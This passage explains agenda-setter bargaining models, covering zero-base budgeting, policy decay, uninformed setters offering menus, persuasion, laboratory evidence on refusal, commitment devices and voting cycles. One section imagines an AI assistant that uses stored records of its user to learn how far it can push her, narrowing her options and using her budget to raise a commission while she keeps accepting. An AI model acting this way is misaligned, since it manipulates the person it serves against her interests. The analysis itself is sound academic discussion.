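Most budget debates are about how much to change last year's figure. Under zero-base budgeting, an agency instead has to justify its whole budget from nothing. When Romer and Rosenthal were writing, Congress was considering legislation that would have required federal programs to undergo a zero-base review, and have their budgets reauthorized, at least every five years. The aim was to eliminate unnecessary and outdated programs. Most critics agreed with the aim but worried about the workload, or about leaving national defense and the federal courts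 with no budget while a review was pending.

Romer and Rosenthal also objected that if the agency controls the proposal and a refusal means no program at all, the reform gives the agency the same threat that Oregon's superintendents had. An agency might welcome the reform, and they suggested as its motto *reculer pour mieux sauter*, French for stepping back in order to jump further. They expected the danger to be greatest when committees were too busy to examine programs that a majority would never let go to zero. They concluded that, for important programs, a fallback above zero would control spending better.

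They offered this as speculation beyond their formal results, but a small calculation shows when it holds. Suppose an agency wants 90, last year's budget was 60, and Congress would ideally spend 50. With the ordinary fallback of last year's budget, spending stays at 60, because the agency won't propose less. With a fallback of zero, the agency can get 90. Now take an outdated program with the same budget, on which Congress would ideally spend 5. With last year's budget as the fallback, the agency again keeps its 60. With a fallback of zero, Congress will accept at most 10.

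So a zero fallback can do what the reformers wanted for a program that Congress barely values, but it can do the opposite for one that Congress values highly. In this example, if Congress's preferences are symmetric, the agency gains from the reform when Congress's ideal budget is above 30, half of last year's budget, and loses if it is below.

The warning applies only where rejecting the agency's proposal would actually leave it with no budget and the agency decides what comes to a vote. A finance office that asks an agency to defend every line of its budget, but can then choose any figure, gets the benefit of the review without letting the agency use the threat of a zero budget. Romer and Rosenthal make a similar exception for a careful review in which people who want low or moderate spending help write the proposal.

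### When the setter controls the fallback

Oregon's formula fits the model's assumption that the setter can't change the fallback. But a law usually fixes only a sum of money, while voters care about the service, and the people who run the service decide what the money buys. If the superintendent can make a fallback of 20 feel like 10 to voters, he gains as much as if the law had cut it to 10.

*The Local Response to Tax Limitation Measures* (Figlio and O'Sullivan, 2001) found evidence that some American cities do something like this. The cities were subject to a statewide tax limit, which voters in some of them could override. Cities with the override option tended to make relatively large cuts to teachers or uniformed police officers and relatively small cuts to administration. This makes the limit look more painful than it has to be, which encourages voters to override it.

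An innocent explanation is that administrative costs are hard to cut quickly. But that should be just as true in cities whose voters can't override the limit, so it doesn't explain why the option to override matters. Figlio and O'Sullivan also found the practice most common in cities run by city managers rather than strong mayors. This may be because an elected mayor has more to fear from voters who have just lost police officers, though cities with managers may differ in many other ways.

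Neglect can worsen the fallback, just as selective cuts can. If the highway department that wants a new bridge also maintains the old one, it has a reason to skip the repairs. In the school example, the superintendent gains by letting the fallback drop to 10. He gains nothing from a further drop, because any fallback between 0 and 10 gives him everything he wants. He also takes a risk, because if the vote fails, he has to run the schools he neglected.

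The setter can gain in this way without deliberately neglecting anything. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin 2016) adds a second dimension, quality, to the Romer–Rosenthal model. An existing policy works less well as the world changes, and everyone dislikes this equally. But only the setter can propose a replacement, so he can include other changes he wants in it.

Suppose the school budget stands at 70, where the one-vote model predicts it will stay, and the resident's dissatisfaction with it is the square of its distance from her ideal of 50, or 400. Each year the old plan fits the district less well, which adds another 100 to her dissatisfaction. The superintendent offers an updated plan that fits the district again but spends more. If she considers only the current vote, she will accept any updated plan that leaves her dissatisfaction at 500 or less, which allows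 a budget of about 72.4. A year later the limit is 600 and the budget can go to about 74.5. After twelve years it reaches 90, twice as far from her ideal as it started, although at every vote she agreed to a plan that was no worse for her than refusing. In Callander and Martin's basic model, policy likewise moves step by step to the setter's ideal, even from positions where the 1978 model predicts no change.

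The setter's leverage comes from harm to the principal, so a change that merely shifts benefits from one side to the other creates none. Callander and Martin contrast two cases. Inflation erodes a minimum wage, but employers gain what workers lose, so the two sides have no shared reason to pass a new law. By contrast, when cars spread through American cities in the early twentieth century, everybody wanted fewer traffic deaths. The traffic laws that followed favored drivers over pedestrians, in line with the balance of political power at the time.

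The people who run a service often learn about its decay before the people who vote on it. In the same model, this gap in knowledge can prevent agreement, so some proposals fail and the damage builds up. This is more likely when decay is slow than when it comes as a sudden crisis.

The setter's advantage also shrinks if voters blame him for the state of things. In *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025), an opposition party that blocks a repair has a chance of taking over the power to propose. When decay is small, the setter may therefore have to move policy toward the opposition to get its consent. The paper's example is the American border security bill of 2024, which President Biden supported although it contained large concessions to Republicans. Senate Republicans blocked it after Donald Trump, then the presumptive Republican nominee for president, argued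 that passing it would help Biden win re-election. When decay is large, the opposition is more willing to accept a policy it dislikes, and the setter gains. Large decay is rare in the model, but it lets the setter move policy so far that the power to propose is still worth having on average.

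## What each side knows about the other

The setter in the 1978 model can propose the edge of the acceptance set because he knows where it is. A superintendent who has to guess will sometimes ask for too much and lose the vote, or ask for less than he could have had. His uncertainty may hurt him without helping the residents, and whether they gain depends on how he responds to it.

Suppose the fallback is 0, the setter's ideal is 100, and the principal's ideal is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The principal accepts any offer up to twice her ideal. A setter who knows her ideal offers twice that figure if it is below 50, and 100 otherwise. The outcome averages 50 when her ideal is below 50 and is always 100 when it is higher, so the overall average is 75.

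A setter who doesn't know her ideal has to choose one offer, x, for every principal he might be facing. She accepts if her ideal is at least x/2, which has a probability of 1 − x/200, so the average outcome is

x × (1 − x/200).

An offer of 60 passes 70% of the time and gives the setter 42 points on average. An offer of 80 passes 60% of the time and averages 48, while an offer of 100 passes half the time and averages 50, the highest average for any single offer. A setter who values every point equally therefore asks for the full 100, even though that offer fails half the time.

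When the setter doesn't know the principal's ideal, he gets 25 points less on average, but she does no better. If her ideal is 30, an informed setter offers 60 and she accepts, while an uninformed one offers 100 and she refuses. Either way she ends up 30 from her ideal. If her ideal is 70, both offer 100 and she accepts. On average, she ends up 25 from her ideal whether or not he knows it. She gains from his ignorance only if he responds by asking for less or by giving her a choice.

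### Why an uninformed setter may offer a menu

He has a reason to do both if he minds a very bad outcome more than he enjoys a very good one. Suppose his loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 100. Then a refusal gives him a loss of 10,000, and asking for 100 gives him an average loss of 5,000. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* finds that his best single offer is 67, which passes two-thirds of the time and lowers his average loss to 4,074.

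He can do better still by letting the principal pick any outcome from 0 to 100. She picks her own ideal every time, and his average loss is 3,333.

| What the setter does | His average loss | Her average distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Offers only 100 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Offers only 67 | 4,074 | 17 |
| Offers everything from 0 to 100 | 3,333 | 0 |
| Learns her ideal and offers the most she will accept | 1,667 | 25 |

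Both sides do better with the full menu than with any single offer, but the setter would much prefer to know the decider's ideal. In this example, keeping that ideal private protects the decider by moving the outcome from an average of 25 away to exactly what she wants.

Kartik and colleagues ask which menu is best for an uninformed setter in general. They define three kinds:

- Full delegation is a menu of everything between the fallback and the setter's ideal.
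- No compromise is a menu with only the setter's ideal on it.
- An interval menu runs from some minimum, c, up to the setter's ideal. Full delegation and no compromise are its two extremes.

The setter always includes his own ideal, because any principal who picks it would otherwise have picked something the setter likes less. To see what else he should include, suppose he starts with full delegation and then removes every option between 40 and 60. A principal whose ideal is 45 moves down to 40, which hurts the setter, and one whose ideal is 55 moves up to 60, which helps him. If the principal's possible ideals are evenly spread, the two effects cancel on average, but the outcomes are more spread out. A setter who values each point equally doesn't mind the extra spread, while one whose losses grow with the square of the distance from his ideal is worse off. If low ideals are more common than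 high ones, the average outcome also falls.

This reasoning leads to the conditions for each menu. Full delegation is best if the density of the principal's ideal never rises between the fallback and the setter's ideal, or if the setter is sufficiently averse to risk. The exact condition, on a scale where the fallback is 0 and the setter's ideal is 1, is that

κF(v) − u′(v)f(v)

never falls as v goes from 0 to 1. Here f is the density of her ideal, F is the probability that it lies at or below v, u is the setter's utility, and κ is the smallest value of −u″, a measure of how sharply his utility curves. The result also requires some possibility that her ideal is at or very near the fallback, or below it.

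A setter who values each point equally does best by not compromising if the density of ideals never falls over the same range, so that high ideals are at least as common as low ones. A setter with squared losses always does better by compromising a little, because moving from 100 to 99 barely hurts him and wins over some principals who would have refused.

An interval menu is best if the setter's losses are linear, squared or a mixture of the two, and the density is log-concave, meaning that the graph of its logarithm never curves upward. The uniform, normal and exponential distributions are all log-concave. If the setter's losses are linear, the density need only have a single peak.

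For example, suppose the setter values each point equally and the probability density of the principal's ideal rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak at 50, then falls in a straight line to 100. His best single offer is about 82, for an average outcome of 54.4. His best menu runs from about 77 to 100, for an average of 55.0. No principal is worse off with the menu. One whose ideal is 50 gets 77 instead of 82, and one whose ideal is 90 gets 90 instead of 82. The menu can start below the best single offer because the lower options win over reluctant principals while enthusiastic ones still choose higher options. Kartik and colleagues prove that this pattern holds under fairly broad conditions, even if the principal can say what she wants before he makes a single offer.

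The original example, in which ideals are evenly spread and the setter values each point equally, is a borderline case because every interval menu gives him an average of exactly 50. He does equally well whether he offers only 100, which leaves the principal 25 from her ideal on average, or offers everything, which gives her what she wants.

In most theories of delegation, people give more discretion to those who share their aims. Here the setter gives more choice to a principal who is likely to disagree with him, because she is more likely to refuse. Kartik and colleagues give an example from 2007, when Congress passed a war-funding bill with an April 2008 deadline for withdrawing American troops from Iraq. President Bush vetoed it, and the next version replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress that left him more discretion. The change fits the theory, but it could also be ordinary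 bargaining, since Congress had learned from the veto what he would refuse.

The setter also has to stick to his first offer. If he can make new proposals after a refusal, Ali and colleagues find that private information may still protect the principal or may help her very little.

### When the setter decides what the principal learns

So far, the principal has known her own ideal policy. A legislator voting on an unfamiliar regulation may not know hers, because it depends on facts she hasn't learned, such as how much environmental harm the regulation prevents. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, the setter doesn't know her ideal either, but he chooses what she will learn about it. If her loss is the square of the distance between the policy and her ideal, she accepts any offer up to twice her best estimate of that ideal.

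If she knows only that her ideal is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, her best estimate is 50, so she accepts 100. The setter tells her nothing and gets 100 every time. He averaged 75 when he knew her ideal and 50 when only she did, so her ignorance helps him more than his own knowledge does. The outcome is on average 50 from her ideal, twice as far as in either of those cases.

Silence works less well if she might want less than the fallback. Suppose her ideal is equally likely to lie anywhere from −50 to 100, where a negative number means a cut below the fallback. Her best estimate is 25, and she will accept at most 50. The setter's best plan is to commission a study that reveals only whether her ideal is above −33. There is an eight-in-nine chance that it is, in which case her estimate rises to 33 and she accepts 67. Otherwise, she learns that she would like a deep cut, but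 the fallback stays in place because nobody else can propose one. The setter's average loss is 2,099, compared with 2,500 if he had said nothing.

If she had known her ideal from the start, his best single offer would also have been 67, but it would have passed only 44% of the time, compared with 89% with the study. The extra votes come from principals with ideals between −33 and 33, all of whom would have been better off refusing.

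Nobody has lied to these principals. Given what they learned from the study, accepting was no worse on average than refusing. But the setter keeps the whole gain, as in the original model. No procedure, including offering a menu, does better for him than a single offer, because a principal who knows only what he has told her has no private information that would force him to leave her a share.

The result depends on the setter publishing whatever the study finds. If he already knew the answer and could merely assert it, the person who decides would ignore him, since he would always claim that her ideal was high. He can make the commitment believable by, for example, seeking someone else's endorsement. In the authors' summary of the paper, an industry lobbyist who wants less regulation seeks the support of a free-market think tank if the legislature is sympathetic, and of a more centrist one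 if it is sceptical. The free-market think tank would object only if deregulation were catastrophic, so legislators learn little from its approval, but sympathetic legislators need little persuading. A setter who can pick the expert can thus get more from his power to propose without anybody giving false advice.

### When the principal cannot tell where a proposal lies

*Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) models voters who know what outcome they want and what happens if a ballot measure fails, but don't know what the measure would do. They also don't know what outcome the setter wants, though they have beliefs about what it might be. The setter knows all of this.

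If voters can't see what a proposal contains, its content can't affect their votes, so the setter gains nothing by moderating and proposes his own ideal. In the school example, the fallback is 20, the resident's ideal is 50 and the superintendent's is 90. If the resident could read the budget, she would reject anything above 80, so he would propose 80. If she can't read it, he proposes 90. Suppose she thinks any budget from 0 to 100 is equally likely. She then expects the proposal to be 25 away from her ideal, which is closer than the fallback at 30 away. She votes yes and ends up 40 away, worse off than if she had voted no.

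Lupia considers two clues that might help her. One is the cost of making a proposal. Suppose everybody knows that getting a budget onto the ballot is so expensive that no superintendent would do it for a change of less than 50. Since the fallback is 20, any proposal must then be at least 70. If all budgets from 70 to 100 are equally likely, she expects the proposal to be 35 from her ideal, which is farther than the fallback, so she votes no. A superintendent who foresees this doesn't pay for the vote. Residents whose ideal is 45 or less don't need to estimate, because they know that no proposal worth paying for can be better for them than the fallback.

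The other clue is an endorsement from a source that voters trust completely, which tells them whether the proposal is above or below the fallback. A resident whose ideal is 10 can safely vote no once she hears that the proposal is above the fallback of 20. But this doesn't help the resident whose ideal is 50, who already suspected it and still votes yes. She needs a more precise clue, such as the superintendent's own ideal. If she learns that he wants 90, she can infer that he has proposed 90, and she votes no.

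The agenda-setter doesn't moderate his proposal when the decider can't read it. She would accept a proposal of 80 if she could read it, but she can't tell 80 from 90, so he might as well propose 90. The clues in Lupia's model help voters choose between the proposal and the fallback, but they don't bring the proposal closer to what voters want.

Lupia also reports laboratory elections based on the model. The table gives the share of votes that matched what a fully informed voter would have cast, and the share of rounds whose outcome an informed majority would have chosen.

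| What voters knew | Votes that matched | Rounds with the informed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | 67% | 55% |
| The setter had paid to propose | 73% | 86% |
| Everything | 95% | 92.5% |

Part of the jump from 55% to 86% probably comes from how Lupia counts right outcomes. If no setter pays to make a proposal, the fallback stands and counts as right by definition, and judging by the number of votes cast, many of the 80 rounds with a cost probably had no election. The modest rise in matching votes, from 67% to 73%, is a better measure of how much voters learned from the clue.

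Outside the laboratory, proposing can be expensive. In California, successful sponsors of ballot initiatives spent an average of $755,000 just to qualify for the November 1988 election, and the two sides spent over $82 million campaigning on five insurance measures. Lupia's exit poll on those measures found that voters who knew prominent groups' positions but couldn't answer questions about the details voted much like similar people who could. This is encouraging, though people who follow endorsements may differ from other voters in ways a poll doesn't capture. In the model, endorsers are also perfectly informed and honest, and the setter doesn't choose them. Lupia acknowledges that people with the resources to inform voters sometimes have reason to mislead them.

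A setter has a reason to moderate his proposal if the principal might be able to evaluate it. In the main example of *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, the setter privately finds eight workable policies and proposes one, which the principal can evaluate only one time in four. A policy drawn at random would benefit both sides 86% of the time, but the policies the setter likes best are the ones that hurt the principal.

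If the decider always approved the proposals she couldn't read, the drafter would propose harmful ones too often for approval to be wise. If she always refused them, he would have no reason to propose anything harmful, so refusing would be a mistake. In equilibrium, she therefore approves about 17% of them, seemingly at random. This keeps him honest most of the time, and 84% of his proposals would benefit both sides, but only 34% of all proposals pass.

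Both sides lose from this distrust. The setter would do better if someone drew one of the eight policies at random and put it to the decider, because she would then have no reason to suspect it. He would also gain, up to a point, from teaching her to evaluate his proposals. Over this range, her better scrutiny doesn't improve his proposals, but more of them pass. So a setter she can't read isn't always in a strong position. In Lupia's model he gets his ideal outcome if voters' prior beliefs happen to favor him, but here she mostly refuses him.

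### Setters that learn from long records

Many setters know their principals well. A salesperson can look up a customer's past purchases, a chief of staff has watched a minister decide for years, and an AI assistant may keep a record of everything its user has asked for. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an assistant that archives each session, recalls it in later ones and builds a model of the user's behavior. In the paper's example, a user mentions being vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in a later session.

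Such records help a setter who wants what the principal wants. If her ideal is 45, he can propose 45 and spare her the search. But if he wants 100, he can learn from the same records that she will accept up to 90. Kartik and colleagues calculate the best interval menu for a setter whose beliefs about her ideal follow a normal curve centred on 45. As the curve narrows, the bottom of the menu rises towards 90. They have no general theorem, but the limit is fairly clear, since a setter who knows her ideal exactly is in the same position as the setter in the 1978 model.

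The assistant doesn't need to know her ideal exactly. Once he can tell from the records that it is at least 40, he can drop everything below 80 from the menu, because she will take 80 rather than the fallback of 0. She would have chosen 45 from the full menu, but now she gets 80. She may not notice the change, because she still prefers his suggestions to doing nothing and still accepts them. A high acceptance rate therefore can't distinguish an assistant that serves her well from one that has learned exactly how far it can push her.

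Revealing her wishes in full may not help the principal. Kartik and colleagues consider a salesperson who earns more commission on better products and decides which ones to show. No type of customer is worse off when all customers keep their tastes private than when all reveal them. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) prove a more general result that covers a principal who can show the setter evidence of her wishes before he makes an offer. She never gains by revealing her ideal exactly, because he then offers the most she will accept, which leaves her no better off than if she had refused.

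Revealing part of the truth can help her, though. When the setter values each point equally and makes a single offer to a principal whose ideal could be anywhere from 0 to 100, he offers 100 if he has no evidence. If she can prove her ideal is below 50, his best offer falls to 50. With an ideal of 40, she then ends up 10 away instead of 40. If she had proved that her ideal was exactly 40, he would have offered 80, and she would still have been 40 away. Principals with ideals of 50 or more can't produce the proof, so he still offers them 100, and they accept. The setter gains too, because his average outcome rises from 50 to 62.5.

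The same theorem shows that partial disclosure can support a very wide range of other outcomes, including some that are worse for the principal, so it doesn't predict that people will find the helpful ones. It also assumes that the principal decides what to reveal, but a setter may work out her limit from her past choices without her ever stating it.

Controls over what an assistant remembers let her make some of that decision herself. In the restaurant example, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* shows a setting that discards the first session when it ends, so the assistant carries nothing into the second. The paper concludes that such controls often reduce usefulness only slightly, although how far anyone can enforce them varies, and existing protocols for AI agents have no field for them. But discarding everything also loses information that helps her. The assistant can use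 her diet to find suitable restaurants and her budget to work out how much it could get her to spend. If it earned a commission on her bill, she would want it to remember the diet and forget the budget.

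## Whether the principal can credibly refuse

Even a setter who knows the principal's ideal exactly needs her to accept a proposal that is barely better for her than the fallback. In the example where her ideal is 50, his is 90 and the fallback is 20, the model predicts that she accepts 80, although refusing it would leave her no further from her ideal. Refusing 70 would leave her 10 points further away, and refusing 60 would leave her 20 points further away. If giving in to a greedy proposal feels as bad to her as moving 15 points further from her ideal, she will refuse anything above 65, so a setter who knows this will propose 65.

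### People who turn down small gains

The simplest test of whether people behave this way is the ultimatum game, in which refusing a proposed split of money leaves both players with nothing. In typical experiments, proposers offer around 40% of the money, and responders reject about half of the offers below 20%. Rejecting such a low offer costs the responder little and the proposer a lot. The school budget is similar, because refusing 70 leaves the principal 10 points further from her ideal and the superintendent 50 points further from his.

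People reject low offers less often when the offers come from a computer. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003), 19 people responded to splits of $10 and rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person, rather than a computer, had made them. Blount (1995) had earlier found, in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, that people would settle for less if a random device chose the split than if the person who stood to gain did.

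Much of the resentment therefore seems to be a response to another person's greed. A principal who sees a proposal as a machine's output may be easier to push to the edge of her acceptance set. But neither experiment used a computer that somebody had programmed to get themselves a good deal, and people might resent such a computer's offers as much as a greedy person's.

### Committees that bargain with a monopoly setter

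Setters in committee experiments meet similar resistance. Eavey and Miller (1984), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, paid committee members according to the option their committee chose, with different payoffs for different members so that their preferences conflicted. In one version, only the setter could make a proposal, and if the committee rejected his single proposal, it got the fallback. In another, he could try again after a rejection. For comparison, some committees let anyone propose.

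When any member could propose, committees tended to settle on the middle member's favorite outcome. A monopoly setter moved the outcome toward what he wanted, but not as far as the model predicts, and he left the other members with significantly more than the minimum that should have won their votes. He did no better or worse when limited to one proposal. Eavey and Miller conclude that a monopoly on the agenda lets its holder bargain with a voting body, but not impose his favorite outcome on it.

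This wasn't a pure test of take-it-or-leave-it offers. Members could talk at length and haggle before voting, so a persuasive member could win concessions before the setter proposed anything. Members also knew only their own payoffs, while the setter knew everyone's, so they could tell that an offer was poor for them but had to guess how much he would gain from it. A setter who sends a written proposal to people he never meets might get a result closer to the model's prediction.

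In another 1984 experiment, the same two researchers gave three-person committees a choice between the outcome that self-interested voting should produce and one that paid everybody reasonably well. Eight committees out of ten chose the fair outcome. They may have preferred fairness, but the economists Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein argued in 1990 that people who ignore small gains would behave the same way. Under either explanation, a setter who offers the bare minimum, which in the model is no gain, risks refusal.

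Setters fall short in other designs too. In *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection*, people competed for the right to propose, and the winners took a significantly smaller share than theory predicts, too small to justify what they had spent on the competition. In *Getting to the Core* (Bottom, Eavey and Miller, 1996), members would not join a coalition if it meant voting against the interests of people they had sided with earlier. A setter can therefore lose the vote on a proposal that would benefit a majority.

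In the agenda-control experiment, the setter had both better information and control of the agenda, and either could have helped him. Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, designed experiments that varied the two separately in the same committee setting. Theories that go back to the sociologist Max Weber attribute officials' influence to expertise, while newer economic models attribute it to control over what a committee votes on. A principal who is thinking of refusing can counter the setter's expertise by hiring her own expert, but an expert can't give her the chance to vote on a budget that nobody has proposed.

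### Voting yes in the hope of a favor

People may also accept proposals that they should refuse under the model. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, put 225 people into three-member committees that voted on three proposals in turn. Each proposal gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two. Since every proposal hurt a majority, selfish members would vote all three down, and the order wouldn't matter. In some sessions a chair chose the order, and in others a computer drew it at random. Each person played 12 rounds with changing partners.

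The table gives the share of members who voted for a proposal that cost them points.

| Session | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot, random order | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Secret ballot, chair's order | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Open ballot, random order | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Open ballot, chair's order | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Members supported early proposals hoping that the people who benefited would return the favor. When a chair set the order and everyone could see the votes, the member whose proposal came second gained an average of 2.4 points by supporting the first one. With a secret ballot, the same support gained that member nothing on average.

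Chairs took advantage of this and put their own proposal first 61% of the time. Doing so lost them very little support from the members they put last. In secret ballots, 19% of these members voted for the chair's proposal, while 22% of the members in last place supported the first proposal when the order was random. The chair's figure was 48% when the chair had put another member's proposal first, but a chair who gives up first place may make everybody more generous. Members may have been forgiving because the experimenters had picked the chairs at random and required them to choose some order.

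In secret ballots, chairs also returned favors more often than other members. Among those whose own proposal had passed first, 48% of chairs voted for the last proposal, compared with 13% of other members.

The chair in this experiment had little formal power, since he couldn't choose the proposals or stop a vote. But the results suggest that open voting can make refusal harder. When the setter can see who voted no, he can later withhold favors from those voters.

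### A legislature that chooses how much to buy

Miller and Moe argue that a legislature can do more than vote no, because it also decides how a bureau has to deal with it. In their basic model, the committee that oversees the bureau wants what the full legislature wants but doesn't know the bureau's costs, so it pays a flat price per unit and chooses how many units to buy. Congress has bought some things in roughly this way. When it was choosing aircraft to support ground troops, the committee had a price for each candidate, such as $4.6 million for a Harrier, and could order as many as it liked.

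If the committee reveals how much it would buy at each price, the bureau can quote the price that brings in the largest budget. The committee does better if it keeps this to itself and makes the bureau first say how much it would supply at every possible price. Since the bureau wants the largest budget, it promises as much as it can afford to supply at each price, which reveals its true average costs. The committee can then pick the amount that suits it best.

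Niskanen's numerical example shows how much this could be worth. Applying Miller and Moe's formulas to the same demand and cost curves gives these results:

| How the legislature buys | Units | Budget | Net benefit to the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 167 | 19,444 | 0 |
| By the unit, after revealing its demand | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| By the unit, after the bureau goes first | 83 | 7,986 | 5,208 |

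Most of the improvement comes from buying by the unit, which doesn't require the legislature to threaten to refuse everything.

Miller and Moe expect real bargaining to fall somewhere between the last two rows. The bureau knows its own costs, and it learns something about what the committee will pay from every budget the committee approves. But the committee's wishes change with its membership, constituents and the issues of the day, while everybody knows that the bureau wants more money. The committee can also set the procedure. They argue that if government ends up far too large, the legislature is bargaining worse than it could. In their model, competition between bureaus would also help the legislature, although Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, found that simply duplicating a bureau was not enough.

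This is a convincing reply to Niskanen as long as the committee shares the legislature's aims. If the committee wants far more than the average legislator, tells the bureau what the legislature would accept, and gives the legislature a single budget to approve or reject, Miller and Moe's model can again predict an output of 167 units. The argument is also of little use in school budget votes, because residents can't make the superintendent quote a price and then choose the quantity themselves.

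### Binding oneself in advance

A principal who can only say yes or no would gain a lot if she could commit in advance to rejecting some proposals. Suppose the fallback is 20 and she commits to rejecting anything above 60. The superintendent prefers 60 to 20, so he proposes 60. She could even set the limit at 50, her ideal, since he prefers that to 20 as well.

Merely announcing the limit won't work. Once the superintendent proposes 70, accepting leaves her 20 from her ideal, while refusing leaves her 30 away. He can see that she will give in, so he ignores the announcement and proposes 80.

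A weak commitment may be no better than none. Suppose she has publicly promised to refuse anything above 60, and the embarrassment of breaking that promise would be as bad for her as moving 10 points further from her ideal. The superintendent then proposes 70. She accepts and ends up 20 points from her ideal and embarrassed, which is exactly as bad for her as refusing. If the embarrassment were as bad as 20 points, he would have to drop to 60, and she could accept without breaking her promise.

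When the same setter will be back next year, a reputation for refusing can make the principal's threat to refuse believable. If she refuses 70, she loses 10 points now, but she gains 20 next year if her refusal persuades him to propose 60 instead of 80. This works only if he believes she might refuse again, and an electorate may find it hard to convince him because its voters change and no single vote gets noticed. Oregon's school boards mostly conceded little after losing a vote, so they don't seem to have worried much about a second refusal.

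The principal's reputation also depends on who gets the blame when a refusal turns out badly. *Pivotal decision making agenda power and collective responsibility attribution* (2024) describes experiments in which people tended to hold whoever had agenda power responsible for a group's decision, rather than whoever had a veto. If people also assign responsibility this way when a refusal closes the schools, voters can refuse without taking most of the blame.

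Written rules can bind an electorate more reliably. Among the five residents with ideals at 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90, a simple majority will pass a budget of 80. If the rules require four votes out of five, the superintendent also needs the resident at 35. She won't accept more than 50, so he proposes 50. The resident at 50 gets exactly what she wants because her vote is no longer enough to pass a budget. But changing the rule has to be harder than passing a budget. Otherwise, the three residents who would accept 70 could waive it.

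A single principal can get the same result by handing the decision to a stricter gatekeeper. A gatekeeper whose own ideal is 35 will accept anything from 20 to 50, so the superintendent again proposes 50. The threat to refuse is credible because the gatekeeper would rather keep 20 than accept 60. A frugal appropriations committee could be the gatekeeper for a legislature, provided the full chamber can't easily overrule it.

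The best gatekeeper in this example has an ideal halfway between the fallback and the principal's ideal. The same person would serve the principal badly against a setter who wanted cuts. If the fallback were 60 and the setter wanted 10, the gatekeeper would agree to 10, but the principal would refuse anything below 40.

### Rejecting some proposals at random

These limits work because the principal knows which budget she wants. If only the setter knows which option would suit her, a fixed limit may rule that option out. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) shows that she can sometimes do better by committing to reject higher proposals with set probabilities.

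In one example, a policy maker can adopt a mild policy, an aggressive policy or neither. Each policy is equally likely to be the right one, and only her adviser knows which it is. She gets 1 from the right policy, −3 from the wrong one and 0 if she adopts neither. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 if she adopts neither, whichever policy is right. If she always took his advice, he would always recommend the aggressive policy and she would lose 1 on average. Without a commitment, her best choice is to adopt neither.

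Now suppose she commits to approve the mild policy every time and the aggressive one half the time. The adviser expects to get 1 from either proposal, so he has no reason to mislead her. If he proposes the right policy, she gets 1 when it is the mild one and 1 or 0 with equal chances when it is the aggressive one, so her average is 0.75.

In the general model, the principal's best outcome can lie anywhere on a line, and the setter always wants a higher outcome. When random rejections are worth using, the principal approves every proposal up to a threshold, rejects higher ones with a probability that rises with the proposal, and rejects everything above a cap.

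For example, suppose the best outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the principal's loss is the square of the distance from it. Suppose also that the fallback always gives her a loss of 2,100, the same as missing the best outcome by about 46 points, and is worth 0 to the setter. Under Hu and Lei's formulas, the threshold is then about 40 and the cap is about 89.

| Proposal | Chance that she approves it | What the setter gets on average |
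|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 50 | 80% | 40 |
| 60 | 67% | 40 |
| 80 | 50% | 40 |
| 90 | 0% | 0 |

The setter proposes 40 if the best outcome is below about 61, and more if it is higher. When the best outcome is 80, he proposes about 66. The principal gives up some accuracy here because a lower proposal needs fewer rejections to deter him from making it when the best outcome is lower. Her average loss is about 600. If she instead approved every proposal up to 50 and none above it, he would always propose 50, and her average loss would be 833.

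This kind of commitment is especially hard to keep. When the adviser in the two-policy example proposes the aggressive policy, the policy maker knows it is the right one, and rejecting it lowers her payoff by 1. To keep the commitment, she would need a lottery she can't override, or enough similar decisions for others to check how often she rejects. The adviser's honesty is also fragile, because he is indifferent between the two proposals. If she approved the aggressive policy 51% of the time, he would always propose it.

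The principal also needs a fallback she can tolerate. In the example with a line from 0 to 100, random rejections stop being worthwhile once the fallback gives her a loss of 7,500 or more, the same loss as missing her best outcome by about 87 points. She then does better by approving anything up to 50, even though she learns nothing from what the setter proposes.

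## Proposals made one after another

A setter who can keep making proposals can't lead a single principal whose preferences stay the same, by small steps, to an outcome she would have rejected as a single proposal. Each step she accepts is at least as good for her as the one before, so she can't end up worse off than she started unless the fallback decays between votes. Suppose her ideal budget is 50 and the fallback is 20. If she accepts 80, that becomes the new fallback, and after that she accepts only budgets between 20 and 80.

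A committee lacks this protection, because a different majority can approve each step.

### Three members and a cycle

Suppose three members rank three options like this:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | z |
| B | y | z | x |
| C | z | x | y |

Suppose a committee of A, B and C votes by majority, the fallback is z, and the setter wants x. If he proposes x directly, B and C vote it down. So he proposes y first, which passes because A and B prefer it to z. Then he proposes x, which passes because A and C prefer it to y. The committee ends up with x, even though B and C prefer z.

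Each member's ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers y to z, x to y, and z to x, which economists call a cycle.

The setter's plan works if members judge each vote on its own. Now suppose he has to announce the order, y and then x, and the members look ahead. If y passes, x will beat it, and if y fails, z will beat x. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between x and z, so B and C block y, even though it is B's favorite.

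But the setter can get around this by announcing that x will be voted on first and y second, with y included only as a threat. If x fails, y will beat z in the second vote. C likes y least, so C joins A in voting for x, which then survives the vote against y.

### How far short-sighted voters can be led

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed how much a setter can gain from cycles when options differ in more than one respect. In the made-up example in the table below, three members vote on packages of school and road spending, and each wants the package closest to her ideal. Their ideals are (40, 40), (60, 40) and (50, 57).

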